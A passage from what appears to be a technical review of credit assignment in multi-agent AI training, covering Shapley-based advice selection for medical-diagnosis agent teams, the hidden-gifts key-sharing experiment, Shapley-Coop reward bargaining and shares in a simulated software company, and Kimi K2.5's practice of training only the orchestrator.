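Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the advice that Shapley-style credit selected. The method often selected advice that helped the specialists agree, such as "integrate peer comments coherently". The other methods more often selected specific rules for choosing between two diseases.

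For example, suppose one specialist draws an inference that adds 0.4 to the group's score, but only if a second specialist has supplied the test result it relies on. A third adds 0.3 to any group by summarising the discussion. Leave-one-out credit gives the inference 0.4 and the summary 0.3. The Shapley value averages each specialist's contribution over all the orders in which they could join the group. The inference comes before the test result in half of those orders and adds nothing in them, so it gets 0.2 and ranks below the summary, which still gets 0.3.

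This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues also suggest that their Shapley estimates were noisy because they sampled only some orders, and they didn't test the two explanations separately. An exact calculation for three specialists needs only eight groups, so a follow-up could remove that noise. Difference rewards beat ratings alone by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the lead disappears at the top five. A single GPT-5 agent put the correct disease first in 39% of cases, as often as the team with advice chosen by ratings, although the team included it in the top ten much more often.

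### Help that the other agent cannot see

Agents can also fail to learn a helpful action because its benefit depends on another agent that doesn't know the action was taken. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studied this with small neural networks instead of language models. Two agents move around a grid and see only the squares near them. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to put down the key after using it. The second agent can't tell whether the first left the key for it or nobody had picked it up yet.

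Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening its own door, and each agent gets a further 2 if both doors open. If the partner finds and uses a dropped key in only 1% of early attempts, dropping the key yields an average reward of 0.02, while using it on one's own door yields 1 immediately. Dropping the key carries no penalty, but the learning signal for doing so is very weak until the partner has learned to find and use it.

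Agents trained with any of the nine learning methods in the main comparison ended with both doors open less often than agents that acted at random. The methods included COMA and several that train a shared estimate of the team's value. Agents trained with COMA and most of the shared-estimate methods almost entirely stopped leaving the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

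Basic policy gradient agents did much better than random when each had a memory and was told what it had just done, because it could then connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Their success varied widely between runs. The more specialised methods tested still failed.

Malenfant and Richards then added a correction to the policy gradient to account for how the value of leaving the key changes as the other agent learns. The version whose success varied least uses only the agent's own policy, as a stand-in for its partner's. LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's actual policy to anticipate the partner's learning, reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable. The correction requires the trainer to know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. Its derivation also assumes that the episode succeeded, so the experiments are better evidence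 than the derivation that the correction works.

A coding agent that leaves clear notes for its successor is in a similar position. The successor may never learn that someone chose to write the notes, and they are worthless until it learns to use them. The experiment suggests that the trainer's inputs should at least include the first agent's actions, but nobody has shown that this is enough for language models on long projects.

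### Bargaining over shares

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents negotiate payments to one another instead of training them. In their simplest game, one agent can pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither wants to pull it. If they agree to split the net gain of 9 equally, the agent that leaves pays the other 5.5, and both end up with 4.5. Agents that negotiated without instructions for reasoning about contributions sometimes reached an agreement, while agents with those instructions cooperated and divided the gain roughly equally.

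Despite its name, the method's printed formula reduces to leave-one-out credit, because every term of the Shapley sum uses the agent's contribution to the full team and the weights add up to 1. In the lever game, each agent could therefore claim the entire 9. The claims would total 18, and only bargaining reduces them to the 9 available.

Hua and colleagues also divided a reward among six agents in a simulated software company. They compared the shares with a range based on how many lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes each agent produced. For a program that calculates body mass index, the percentages were:

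| Role | Range based on output | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5 | 15 |
| Counsellor | 2.1–6.4 | 3 |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4 | 20 |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7 | 25 |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1 | 25 |
| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9 | 12 |

The technology officer made two decisions and received as large a share as the programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and fixed three bugs. For a second program, four of the six shares fell within their ranges. The ranges measure the amount of work, not its effect on the product, so even a perfect match would not show that the shares reflected contributions to the outcome.

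### Training one agent and freezing the others

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 and freezes its sub-agents, so it doesn't need to divide credit among them. Rewarding the orchestrator for the whole outcome gives a correct gradient, and the frozen sub-agents need no training signal.

If the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator can learn to work around their weaknesses but can't remove them. Suppose a sub-agent answers 80% of broad questions correctly and 95% of narrow ones. The orchestrator can learn to ask narrow questions, but training it won't raise either percentage. Freezing the sub-agents also leaves the temporal problem unsolved, because one final grade still doesn't show which of the orchestrator's decisions helped.

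Moonshot's report describes one large system that avoids dividing credit among agents, but this doesn't show that developers generally avoid it. Others train every agent, as in SHARP and the teams of Zarov and colleagues.

### Outcomes that arrive within minutes

None of these experiments included a person in the team, and in all of them the outcome was available as soon as the run ended. They differed in the number of agents and in what they scored:

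| Experiment | Agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | A planner and one or more workers | Whether the answer was right |
| CCPO and SEPO | 2 | Whether the answer to a maths problem was right |
| COSAC, science questions | 4 | Correct answers and agreement |
| COSAC, programming | 4 | Share of tests passed |
| Medical discussions | 3 specialists and a coordinator | Whether the diagnosis was right |
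| Hidden gifts | 2 | Which doors opened |
| Shapley-Coop | 2, 4 or 6 | Game points, or the amount of work produced |

The short wait for outcomes affects both the number of updates and the choice of method. SHARP's training used 180 updates, and each batch took about 22 minutes even with all the masked answers. If each update had to wait six months for its outcomes, the same training would take 90 years.

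SHARP and CCPO also need something the software company can't get, a grade for an answer the team never delivered. COSAC needs grades only for work the team completed, so it is easier to adapt to late results. But it still used 360 graded runs for each task in the programming test.
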